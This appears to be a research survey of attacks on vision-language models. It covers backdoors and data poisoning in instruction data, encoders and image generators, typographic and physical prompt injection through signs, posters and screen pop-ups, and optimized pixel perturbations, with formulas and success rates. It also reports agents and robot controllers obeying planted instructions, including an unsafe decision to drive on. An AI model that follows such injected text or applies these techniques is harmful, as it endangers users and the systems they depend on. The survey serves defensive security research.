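The attacker first chooses a trigger and a target output. For a classifier, the target is a wrong label, but a vision-language model allows more kinds of target. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, tests five: refusing to answer, adding a fixed phrase to a correct answer, ignoring safety rules, calling a car a banana, and describing the Mona Lisa regardless of what the picture shows.

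The attacker then takes ordinary training samples, each consisting of an image, a question and an answer. The attacker adds the trigger to the images, replaces the answers with the target output, and mixes the altered samples with clean ones. Training on the mixture minimizes a clean loss plus a triggered loss:

L(θ) = Σ_clean ℓ(f_θ(I, x), y) + λ Σ_poisoned ℓ(f_θ(I′, x), y*).

θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ(I, x) is its output for image I and question x, and ℓ measures how far that output is from the desired answer. I′ is an image with the trigger, y is the correct answer and y* is the attacker's target. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ and add further terms, while one who only supplies data must accept λ = 1 and can strengthen the second term only by adding samples.

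Finally, the attacker tests the model on new images. The triggered success rate is the share of images containing the trigger that produce the target output. The attacker also tests images without the trigger to measure clean accuracy and check whether the target output appears when it should not.

Making a backdoor reliable can conflict with preserving the model's normal behavior on clean images, as Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*. They trained a captioning model on 3,000 clean image-text pairs and 3,000 poisoned copies. With the ordinary loss, the target phrase appeared in 99.9% of captions for triggered images, but also in 62.7% of captions for clean ones. Penalizing the model for departing from its original behavior on clean images removed the backdoor altogether. Adjusting the balance between clean and poisoned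 samples during training instead gave rates of 99.9% and 0%, but made the captions for clean images worse. The full method combines both changes with a loss term for the triggered captions, and kept those rates without reducing caption quality.

One backdoor trigger was a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, which would cover less than 0.8% of a 224 × 224 image. Other attacks blend a faint second picture into the whole image or use an optimized perturbation as the trigger. *Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks image classifiers, using a neural network to hide the trigger along the edges of objects, where it is meant to survive image transforms.

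### What a poisoning rate means in samples

The poisoning rate is the share of a dataset's samples that are poisoned. At 1%, an attacker needs 35 samples in a fine-tuning set of 3,500, or 200 in a set of 20,000. They would need 4 million in a collection of 400 million image-text pairs, roughly the number used to train the original CLIP vision encoder. An attacker might slip 35 samples into a small public dataset, but supplying 4 million would be a major operation.

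Image triggers often need a fairly high rate. *BackdoorVLM* combined 20,000 clean samples with either 200 or 1,000 poisoned ones, for rates of about 1% and 5%, and trained the open model LLaVA-1.5 on each mixture. A 30 × 30 patch of noise served as the trigger:

| Target output | Success at about 1% | Success at about 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Added phrase | 0.0% | 98.3% |
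| Jailbreak | 32.3% | 99.7% |
| "Banana" for "car" | 17.1% | 71.7% |
| Mona Lisa | 0.6% | 65.4% |

The trigger explains little of even the 32.3% success rate for jailbreaks at the lower rate, because the model complied with 26.1% of harmful requests without it. At 1%, a faint overlay across the whole image worked better than the patch, with a success rate for refusals of 97.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and 64.3% on Qwen2.5-VL. Trigger words in the user's question succeeded almost 100% of the time on both models.

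The models trained on a trigger word and an image patch together relied mainly on the word. The patch alone did not trigger refusals or added phrases. An attacker who controls only the image therefore cannot count on a backdoor trained with a combined trigger.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) also found that attack success fell steeply at low poisoning rates. With a patch trigger on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, success was 100% at a poisoning rate of 50%, 98.8% at 10% and zero at 0.1%. A less visible trigger that varied from image to image succeeded only 37.1% of the time at the 10% rate. The paper used 50% in its main experiments, following earlier work, but few attackers who only contribute to a dataset could supply half of it.

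However, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

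These were text models, and the trigger was a phrase that made them produce gibberish. The researchers saw the same pattern when fine-tuning text models to obey harmful requests, but they did not test images. The two vision-language experiments cannot show whether the pattern holds for images, because they changed the number of poisoned samples and the poisoning rate together. Testing this would require keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones. If the pattern does hold, poisoning a very large image collection would be far easier than one would expect from the poisoning rates.

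### Poisoned instruction data

The most direct way to backdoor a vision-language model is through its instruction data, the examples that teach it how to answer questions about images. Lyu and colleagues' full method uses this approach, although it also requires the attacker to control the training. When they applied it to the open model BLIP-2, the model inserted the target phrase into at least 99.7% of captions for images containing the trigger, across three photo collections. Quality scores for captions of clean images fell by about 3% at most.

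The method did more damage to question answering. It succeeded on 97.7% and 98.3% of triggered images in two tests, but scores on clean images fell from 45.0 to 39.4 and from 66.1 to 60.9. An owner who still had the original model could notice this loss of about five points by comparing the two, but someone who downloaded only the backdoored version couldn't make that comparison.

In *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA-1.5's question-answering score fell from 76.7 to about 75.3 with 1% of samples poisoned and to about 74.3 with 5%. The additional training probably caused most of the first drop, since the score fell even where the backdoor failed to form. The benchmark compares its models with the original LLaVA-1.5, not with a copy trained on the same clean data, so it cannot exactly separate the effect of the poisoning from that of the additional training.

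All these attacks fix the payload before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, removed this limit for image captions. Their poisoned samples have a small picture pasted into one corner and a caption that describes only that picture. Because the pasted picture differs from sample to sample, the model learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest of the image. The attacker can choose a new caption after training by finding or generating a picture that matches it.

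A visible picture in the corner would look suspicious, so the attacker replaces it with a faint perturbation. The attacker adjusts the corner's pixels until a public vision encoder's output resembles its output for the pasted picture. Each trigger took about five minutes to compute in the faster setting.

On LLaVA-1.6, the visible picture produced the chosen caption 92% of the time, and the perturbation (with a budget of 16) 86% of the time. None of the targets had appeared in the poisoned data. Two earlier multi-target methods scored over 97% on targets fixed in advance but zero on a new one. Clean accuracy on a standard question-answering test was 60.18 without the backdoor and 60.45 with it. An unpoisoned model gave the target caption for only 1.67% of the perturbed images, which confirms that the training caused the effect.

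An attempt counted as a success if a program judged the output similar enough in meaning to the target caption. The attack can therefore make a model report a dog that is not there, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether it could deliver an exact command or make an agent act.

A person checking the data could also easily spot the poisoned training samples, because each has a visible inset and a caption that does not match the main picture. Clean-label poisoning avoids the mismatch by leaving the original captions in place. *CBV* (2026) proposes an attack of this kind, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for developers to use it. The attacker knows nothing about their models and has no role in the training.

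### A poisoned vision encoder

Developers often build on a published vision encoder and leave it unchanged while training the rest of the model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduces BadVision, which exploits this practice by planting a backdoor in the encoder. Models built on that encoder can inherit the backdoor, and the attacker needs no access to the language model or its instruction data.

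The attacker starts with a clean encoder, 5,000 images and a target picture, such as a cat on a carpet. The attacker first computes one perturbation that moves the encoder's output for any image toward its output for the target picture. The attacker then retrains the encoder so that its output for perturbed images matches the target's, while its output for clean images stays close to the original. A third term in the loss trains the encoder to ignore other perturbations, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

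The attacker runs the training and uses every image both with and without the trigger, so the poisoning rate is not a useful measure. With a perturbation budget of 8, the captions of 98% to 100% of triggered images mentioned the main subject of the target picture. The tests covered five image collections and two models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Without the trigger, LLaVA-1.5's performance fell by an average of 1.4 points across eight benchmarks.

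Liu and Zhang also tried a single perturbation for all images on the unmodified encoders. It succeeded in 10% to 53% of cases with LLaVA-1.5 and in at most 3% with MiniGPT-4. Modifying the encoder was therefore much more effective, and it took only eight hours of computation for LLaVA's encoder. This gives the attacker control over what the model appears to see, so the model can answer every question about a triggered photo as if it showed the cat.

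### A poisoned image generator

In CuePoison, an attack by Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) in *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, the attacker poisons a text-to-image model and publishes it. A victim installs the model and generates pictures with innocent prompts, unaware that many contain a faint logo or shape. When the victim asks a separate, unmodified AI editor to change a picture, the editor may turn the faint cue into a clearly visible object. For example, if the victim asks the editor to add a car, a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo can influence which car appears.

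Unlike a conventional backdoor, this one does not need a trigger. The generator adds the cue in response to ordinary prompts, and the victim delivers the image to the editor. The attacker trains the generator first on images with a fairly visible cue, then on images with progressively fainter versions of it. The loss gives extra weight to the area containing the cue, because the cue would otherwise be too faint to affect the training much.

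The researchers poisoned the open generator FLUX.1-dev separately for six cues: three company logos, a dragon, a tornado and Mount Fuji. On average, 84.17% of the generated images contained the cue. After editing by Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.1, 48.13% of all the generated images clearly showed the attacker's logo or shape.

The second figure covers only edits related to the cue, which the researchers selected in advance. In a preliminary test with a logo embedded directly in the image, Gemini rendered the Mercedes-Benz logo in 45% of edits that added a car but only 3% of edits that added a laptop. The attacker cannot choose which edits the victim requests, so the rate across all edits would be lower.

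Some edited pictures would have contained the target without an attack, since a request for a storm can produce a tornado. Among images that contained the cue, the attack raised the rate at which the target appeared by an average of 39.9 points over unpoisoned images. Multiplying by the 84.17% injection rate gives a net effect of roughly 34 points across all generated images. That is still substantial, but the payload is a visual preference, and the experiment does not show that a poisoned generator can insert a written instruction for another model to follow.

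### The cost of access

These attacks require little computing power from the attacker. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned LLaVA model in about 20 minutes, and an attacker who only contributes data leaves the training to the victim. The difficult part is getting poisoned data into the victim's training set or persuading the victim to adopt a poisoned model.

The reported success rates don't include the chance of getting a backdoor into the victim's system, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Suppose an attacker gets the backdoor in with probability q, the trigger then works with probability p, and the attacker submits n triggered images. The expected number of successes is q × p × n. With p at 99% and q at 1%, 1,000 triggered images yield about 10 successes on average. The attacker will usually get none, but will get about 990 in the 1% of cases where the backdoor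 gets in.

An employee or contractor who prepares training data may have a high q. A stranger who uploads a dataset hoping a particular company will use it probably has a very low q. A stranger who does not care which company is affected has better odds with a popular dataset or vision encoder. None of the vision-language studies poisoned the training of a closed commercial model, and CuePoison reached commercial editors only through images from an open generator.

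An attacker with access also has to act before the victim trains or installs the model, and later clean training may weaken the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues observed in a text model. The effort makes most sense for someone who expects to attack the same model many times. For a single attack on a commercial assistant, a method that needs only the image would be better.

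## The case for readable text in the image

Developers train vision-language models to read, so anyone who can edit a photo or print a sign can try to attack one by putting the payload in the picture as text. Proponents argue that this requires no gradients, surrogate model or knowledge of how the service prepares images. The attacker also doesn't need access to the model's training, which is the main difficulty with backdoors.

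Experiments on models from 2023 to 2025 largely support this. Newer models differ widely in how often they follow such text, and large, clear letters that work well on a model are also easy for people to see.

### From labels to instructions

The idea goes back to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described parts of CLIP that responded to a concept whether it appeared as an object, a symbol or a written word. This made the model easy to fool. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod, and a dog for a pizza when the picture included the word "pizza". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls these typographic attacks and attributes them to CLIP's ability to read.

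CLIP only scores how well descriptions fit a picture, so a word written in the picture served as false evidence about what it showed. A vision-language model can also treat text as an instruction. *QuISE* (2026) traces how later attacks put another task in the image to replace the user's. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* that printing a single target word on a photo had little effect on the answers of vision-language models, while printing an instruction to output that word often worked.

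### Reading and obeying

In a small test from *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, every model could transcribe an instruction written on a photo of a tiger, but only the largest ones followed it.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap using 2,000 photos. They counted a success only if the model's whole answer matched the attacker's target. LLaVA-1.6 never gave the target answer at 7, 13 or 34 billion parameters, but did so 69% of the time at 72 billion. The success rate for Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.3% at 7 billion parameters to 90% at 72 billion. The smaller models could often transcribe the instruction when asked, so poor reading does not explain their resistance. For InternVL-2.5, the success rate fell from about 26% at 38 billion parameters to 2% at 78 billion, so size is not the whole explanation either.

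Getting better at reading text in images can still make a model more vulnerable, because it picks up instructions it would otherwise miss. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed printed instructions in only 16% to 35% of simulated trials, far less often than most other models. The researchers suspect that it was worse at reading text in images. A successor that reads better would lose this accidental protection unless its developers also taught it which instructions to ignore.

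Most instruction training uses typed text, so models may have a weaker tendency to follow instructions in images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of harmless instructions that could not both be followed, one typed and one in an image. The models almost always followed either kind when it appeared alone. When given both, they were 2 to 300 times as likely to follow the typed one, depending on the model.

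The researchers then hid malicious instructions in documents and supplied each document either as text or as a picture of the text. An attack succeeded if the model called the software function that the attacker had chosen. These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Success as typed text | Success as an image |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
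| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% |

Typed text is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can use either, but one who controls only an image could still succeed against some of these models. The zeros come from fixed attack templates. When attackers tailored their wording to image delivery, the worst-case rate on GPT-5.4 mini rose to 17.8%. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on harmless instructions in images narrowed the gap. A developer who trains an assistant to follow handwritten notes or marked-up screenshots could unintentionally make it more vulnerable.

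Instruction-hierarchy training, by contrast, teaches a model which source takes priority when instructions conflict. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) trained small Qwen3-VL models on conflicts between a typed system instruction and a user's request, which was typed in half the cases and shown as an image in the other half. The instructions conflicted on matters such as formatting, and a program checked whether the model had followed the right one.

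The training carried over to harmful requests written in images. The 4-billion-parameter model originally complied with 27.97% of them. Adding safety rules to its system prompt cut this to 13.81%, and also training it on typed conflicts cut it to 9.84%. With the mixed training, the rate was zero. A harder attack, which split the harmful request between image and text, still succeeded 5.4% of the time, down from 29%.

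These tests were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The system prompt told the model to treat instructions in an image as part of the user's input, which is wrong when the user has uploaded a stranger's photo. To protect that user, training would also have to teach the model to give text in the photo lower priority than the user's own question.

### The trade-off between legibility and visibility

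Experiments published by Nagaraja and colleagues in March 2026 show how success changes as the text becomes harder to see. The researchers sent each altered photograph to GPT-4-turbo, already an old model by then, five times per configuration. They included no question with the photograph, which helped the attacker because no user request competed with the payload.

The first test used 12 wordings in large letters and a conspicuous color. The lowest success rate was 73%, and two wordings, including one that relied on repetition, reached 100%. The researchers then shrank the letters of the eight wordings that had scored at least 90%, but kept the color conspicuous. Finally, they tried three ways of blending one of the best wordings into the background. A segmentation program found large, even areas of the photo for the text.

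| How the text appeared | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Large, conspicuous letters | 73–100% |
| Conspicuous letters, font scale 0.30 | 37.88% |
| Font scale 0.25 | 26.75% |
| Font scale 0.20 | 10.00% |
| Font scale 0.15 | 1.00% |
| Font scale 0.10 | 0.00% |
| One color matched to the whole region, objects named | 64% |
| One color matched to the whole region | 41% |
| Color matched letter by letter | up to 25% |
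| Each pixel blended with the photo | up to 10% |

The font scale is a multiplier in the drawing software. In the first test, the text started at a scale of 1.0 and shrank only if it did not fit, and the eight wordings averaged about 95% success. At 0.30 they averaged 38%, and success was still rising with size. The attack therefore begins to work fairly often at the researchers' suggested threshold of about 0.3, but becomes reliable only at much larger scales.

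Color involves the same trade-off. Pixel blending hid the text best, but it broke up the letters' outlines, and the model often failed to detect them. Using a single color for the whole text kept the outlines intact. Changing the wording to name the objects in the photo and tell the model to ignore them raised success from 41% to 64%, with no change in color or position. With less contrast, the same wording succeeded as little as 18% of the time.

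The 64% figure is the best result for text meant to be inconspicuous, but Nagaraja and colleagues did not report asking anyone whether they noticed it. The curve combines measurements of the model's responses with the researchers' own judgment of what people would notice.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 harmful requests printed in black on plain white images at 12 font sizes. Success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.2% at 6 pixels, 10.5% at 8 and 21.6% at 10, and larger letters brought no further gain. Mistral-Large-3 went from 15% to 67.9% and then 73.5% over the same three sizes. Once the letters are easily legible, enlarging them only makes them easier for people to spot. Success then depends on how readily the model complies, which is why the two models leveled off at such different rates.

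The font-size results also show that the attacker cannot ignore preprocessing entirely. If a service shrinks a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,500, text in a 20-pixel font becomes 7.5 pixels, close to the bottom of the legible range. Unlike in a scaling attack, the attacker does not need to know the resampling method, but must use larger letters to allow for the shrinking.

*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* measures how the attack's success varies with an exact limit on the text's visibility. The attack drew a wrong answer onto photos of cats and dogs within a fixed perturbation budget, and LLaVA-Next-72B then had to choose the animal's breed from four options. The model gave the attacker's answer 37.6% of the time with a budget of 8, 65.4% with 16 and 76.6% with 32. These are the best results from several font sizes and numbers of repetitions, so an attacker who had to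 choose the settings in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

The background largely determines how faint the text can be, because a busy photo obscures weak letters that would stay readable on a flat surface. Cheng and colleagues found that most models could still transcribe text that was nearly the same shade as a plain black or white background. This fits the earlier phone-screen experiment, in which models read a sentence at 2% opacity. Neither result shows that a model would obey such text unprompted, but a blank wall, a document margin or an empty part of a web page gives an attacker a better trade-off between stealth and readability than the average photograph.

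### Text on physical objects

An attacker can also print the payload and leave it where a camera will record it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) describes an attacker who knows the assistant's name but cannot query the target system or see the user's request. A language model writes about 100 candidate instructions that address the assistant by name. An open vision-language model tries to read each one in simulated scenes, and the attacker keeps the one it reads most accurately. The attacker uses CLIP's attention maps to choose where to place the object carrying the text, such as a paper bag or a poster.

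Models were more likely to follow an instruction that addressed them by name. In a small demonstration, all four models ignored text addressed to someone else and followed text that used their assigned name.

The researchers tested ten models in two simulators, one of a city and one of building interiors, on question answering, planning and navigation. Most combinations had success rates above 70%. They then used a small camera-equipped vehicle in an office, elsewhere in a building and on an outdoor road, where six models had navigation success rates of 80% to 98%. An attempt counted as a success if the target word appeared anywhere in the response, which is a fairly loose test.

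Success depended heavily on how much of the image the object filled. In the city simulator, GPT-4o followed the instruction 92% of the time when the object covered 13% of the image, 84% at 5% and only 8% at 3%. Ten volunteers rated the text's readability at those sizes as 5, 4 and 2 out of 5. On the real vehicle, GPT-4o's rate fell from 93% at one meter to 36% at five, and the readability rating again fell from 5 to 2. Text that was small or distant enough to be hard for people to read was also hard for the model to follow. The attack's stealth therefore depends on passersby finding nothing odd about a bag or poster with writing on it.

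In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker more knowledge, including the vehicle's task and system prompt. They searched for the wording and colors that worked best across many images of a scene, then printed the resulting sign. In one experiment, a second robot blocked a small robot car's path, so the car should have stopped. GPT-4o told the car to drive on in 4.28% of cases without a sign, 87.76% with a sign on the blocking robot, and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. In one case, GPT-4o noted a possible collision but still took the sign to mean that it was safe to proceed.

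Simple signs did not always work. A driving system ignored a one-word command on a sign and correctly stopped for pedestrians, but it obeyed the same word after the researchers changed the sign's colors. Wording generally mattered more than appearance. In a simulated drone landing, GPT-4o chose the dangerous roof 6.3% of the time when the researchers optimized only the appearance, 25.5% when they optimized only the wording and 72.75% when they optimized both. Plain text needs no gradients, but trial and error still made these attacks much more effective.

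### Text on screens

AI agents that operate computers work partly from screenshots, so anyone who can post a message or buy an advertisement can put text in front of them. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 306 pages built to imitate five services. The attacker's instructions, such as to upload or delete private files, appeared in pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news pages, and in ordinary messages on the chat and email pages. Three language models judged each attempt by majority vote.

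The researchers tested two Claude models with full control of a computer and six models that could use only a browser:

| Imitated service | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | Six browser agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 4.4% | 31.7% | 73.7–100% |
| Booking.com | 12.2% | 36.7% | 75.4–98.3% |
| BBC News | 0.0% | 16.7% | 49.1–96.5% |
| Messenger | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7–76.7% |
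| Email | 44.9% | 37.2% | 30.0–50.0% |

The browser results are weak evidence about images, because the payload was also in the page's HTML, where those agents could read it as text. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, carried out 79% of the attacks on the Amazon page. The computer-use agents relied on screenshots, so their rates of 0% to 51.3% are a better measure of visual injection. These agents also had defenses from Anthropic that the browser agents lacked.

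Success also depended on how well the payload fitted the user's task. When the user asked for replies to emails, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.67% of the time, compared with 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. An attacker who cannot see the user's request does not know which case applies.

Realistic presentation seems to matter less. *MIRAGE* (2026) placed payloads in user-generated content on the screens of ten phone apps and found all five tested agents vulnerable, but an example's realism did not predict whether it worked. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) likewise reports that plainly visible handwritten or printed tasks can distract models from the user's question. Cao and colleagues assume that the user has delegated the task and is not watching the screen, in which case the attacker can use large, clear letters unnoticed.

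## The case for optimized perturbations

Anyone who looks closely can read an instruction on a sign or a pop-up, but proponents of optimized perturbations claim that an attacker doesn't need visible words. The attacker uses a model's gradients to calculate small pixel changes that steer its output while the picture still looks like an ordinary photo. The main problem with steganography is that the model has to decode the hidden message. Optimized perturbations avoid this because the attacker fits them to the way the model already responds to images.

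Researchers first studied such perturbations in image classifiers, which remain vulnerable after years of work. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) note that on a standard benchmark of small images, with an attack budget of 8, the best classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023. They warn that vision-language models could be just as hard to protect.

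Experiments strongly support the proponents' claim when the attacker has the model's weights. Without the weights, the attacker can often change how the model describes an image, but has much more trouble making it output a specific sentence.

### Moving toward a target within a budget

The attacker starts with an image x and a target t, such as a vision encoder's output for a different picture. The task is to find the change δ that brings the encoder's output as close as possible to the target:

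maximize M(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is the encoder, M measures similarity, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any color value, and ε is the limit on that change, called the perturbation budget. A scaling attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen result, whereas this attack searches for the best result within the perturbation budget.

The usual method is projected gradient descent, which improves δ in many small steps:

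δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇M), −ε, ε).

The gradient ∇M shows how the similarity changes with each color value, and α is the step size. Clipping brings any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

For example, an attacker might start with three color values of 120, 64 and 200, a budget of 4 and a step of 3. Earlier steps have moved the values to 123, 61 and 203. The gradient is now +0.02, −0.04 and −0.01, so the attacker should raise the first value and lower the other two. The step uses only the gradient's signs, which gives 126, 58 and 200. The first two values are now 6 away from their starting points, so clipping sets them to 124 and 60. The third is within the budget and stays at 200. The attacker then calculates a new gradient and repeats the process.

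Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose changing a value by 1 shifts the similarity by a millionth on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If the gradient stayed constant, changing every value by 4 in the direction that raises the similarity would add about 0.6. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

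### Forcing the output of a known model

An attacker with the whole model can optimize its answer directly:

minimize Σ_q ℓ(F(x + δ, q), y*).

F is the complete vision-language model, y* is the text the attacker wants, and ℓ increases as the model becomes less likely to produce that text. The sum covers many possible user questions q so that the image also works on questions the attacker did not foresee.

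Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, gave an early demonstration on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They first tried to make an image's encoding match that of a written prompt. This failed because the image encoder and the language model's text embeddings come from separate models, and no image produces an encoding close to that of the text. Researchers call this the modality gap. PandaGPT's encoder also encodes a whole image in the space of a single text token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

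Optimizing an image to produce a chosen output worked. In one example, the image made LLaVA begin its answer by saying it would follow an instruction to talk like a pirate. That answer became part of the chat history, so the model kept following the instruction in later turns. However, the user could see the instruction in the first answer. The researchers also did not limit the size of the pixel changes, and they presented individual examples rather than success rates.

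Bailey and colleagues supplied the missing measurements two months later, using a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model. Besides jailbreaking, they tested images meant to make the model output one exact sentence, copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker, or respond as if a written prompt had stated that the Eiffel Tower was now in Rome.

| Perturbation budget | Exact sentence | Email command | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
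|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The exact-sentence test used 1,000 user instructions that were not part of the optimization, and even one extra word counted as a failure. A budget of 4 was therefore enough to control this model precisely.

Imitating a prompt was much harder. The model had to apply the false claim to different questions, for example by naming the Tiber when asked which river flows past the tower. There were only 20 such questions, so the 10% success rate at a budget of 16 represents two answers, but the contrast with 99% for the fixed sentence is too large to be chance. A small perturbation can make a known model repeat a fixed reply far more easily than it can make the model apply a new claim to different questions.

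### Matching features on a surrogate

The images that Bailey and colleagues optimized on LLaVA never worked on the other model they tried. An attacker without the target's weights needs to optimize for something that different models are more likely to share, usually the image encoder's features.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two versions of this approach, known as feature matching. Both used open encoders such as CLIP as surrogates, with a budget of 8. One version maximized f(x + δ)ᵀg(c), the similarity between the altered image and a target sentence c, where g is the surrogate's text encoder. The other used an image generator h to draw what the sentence described, then maximized f(x + δ)ᵀf(h(c)), the similarity between the altered image and that picture.

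Matching the sentence scored higher on the surrogates. With one CLIP model, it gave a similarity of 0.570 to the target sentence, compared with 0.302 for matching the picture. The generated picture itself scored only 0.313. The photo altered to match the sentence therefore scored higher than an actual picture of the subject, which suggests that the optimization had exploited peculiarities of that surrogate.

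On other models the order reversed, and picture matching worked better than sentence matching. Scores measure how closely each model's answer resembled the target sentence. MiniGPT-4 scored 0.417 with clean images, 0.443 after sentence matching and 0.522 after picture matching. LLaVA's score barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.397 and 0.400.

An attacker who can query the target model many times can improve on this without access to the model's weights. The attacker submits slightly different copies of the image and compares the answers to estimate which pixel changes help. Applying this method to the picture-matched images raised the scores to 0.614 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.542 on LLaVA.

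### The tension between stealth and control

Altering an image to match a natural picture changes the image's general meaning. That is enough if the attacker wants the model to report a sports car, because many different encodings and captions will work. But no natural picture corresponds to a sentence such as "Search ICML website" (ICML is a machine-learning conference), and a model that reports a website or a conference has not produced that sentence.

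*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that perturbations transfer better between classifiers than between vision-language models partly because classifiers have far fewer possible outputs. A classifier with K labels has K possible outputs, while a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible outputs of length L. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible outputs of ten tokens.

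Ding and colleagues describe a trade-off in which perturbations are hard to see but control the wording poorly, while visible text controls it well. They report that two earlier feature-matching methods had each exceeded 90% success in making commercial models describe a chosen natural picture. When they gave the same methods a picture of a written sentence as the target, success on GPT-4o was 43% and 47%. The comparison is rough because the targets and tests were different.

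This trade-off mainly affects attackers who do not have the target's weights. Ding and colleagues cite *Image Hijacks* as failing to force a specific sentence under a perturbation budget, but it failed only at budgets of 1 and 2. At budgets of 4 or more, its attack on a model whose weights were known was both faint and precise.

### CoTTA's combination of faint text and perturbation

CoTTA, an attack that Ding and colleagues revised in August 2026, is meant to regain control of the wording by combining two methods. It draws the target sentence faintly across the middle of the image, then adds a perturbation, and the two together must stay within a budget of 16. At each step, the program adjusts the size and angle of the text along with the perturbation.

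The optimization has two targets. One is the target sentence, which the program paraphrases so that the result depends less on one wording. The other is an image of the sentence in white letters on black. The attacker maximizes

M = cos(f(x′), f(G)) + cos(f(x′), g(p)) + M_local,

where x′ is the altered image, G is the target image, p is the sentence, and f and g are the surrogate's image and text encoders. Cos measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction. The last term compares x′ and G patch by patch, because the overall encoding loses detail that wording depends on.

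The target image also changes during the attack. The program perturbs it to bring its encoding closer to the sentence's and further from the altered photo's. If the target didn't move away from the photo, the surrogate could encode the two images so similarly that the attacker could no longer use the target to guide changes to the photo.

To find out which parts mattered, Ding and colleagues removed them one at a time and asked GPT-4o to caption 100 images. They compared each caption with GPT-4o's own caption of the target image and, as a stricter test, with the target sentence.

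| Version of the attack | Looser test | Stricter test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything included | 81% | 74% |
| No matching to the sentence | 75% | 70% |
| No updating of the target image | 73% | 68% |
| No faint text | 66% | 54% |
| No image-to-image matching | 27% | 22% |

Image-to-image matching contributes by far the most, which agrees with the 2023 finding that pictures make better targets than sentences. The faint text adds 15 to 20 points. Matching the sentence adds only 4 to 6 points, which could be chance with 100 images. No version used the faint text alone, but the researchers say it had little effect by itself unless the user asked about text in the picture.

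The 66% result is better evidence for the perturbations themselves, because the full attack also puts letters in the image. But the target was still a picture of letters, so the attack may rely on the model's ability to read.

The threshold for success was also low. A language model scored how similar each answer was to the target, and any score above 0.3 counted, even in the stricter test. In that test, the full attack's average similarity across all 100 images was 0.339, so the successful answers averaged at most about 0.46, far from word-for-word control. In a larger test of 1,000 images, the stricter success rate on GPT-4o fell to 64.7%.

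CoTTA was more precise with a shorter target. GPT-4o gave the target answer, "None of the above", to science questions 82% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.820, so almost every success must have been a near-perfect match. But that phrase is already a plausible answer to a multiple-choice question, which makes it easier to force than an unrelated command. Success rates on other commercial models ranged from similar to almost zero.

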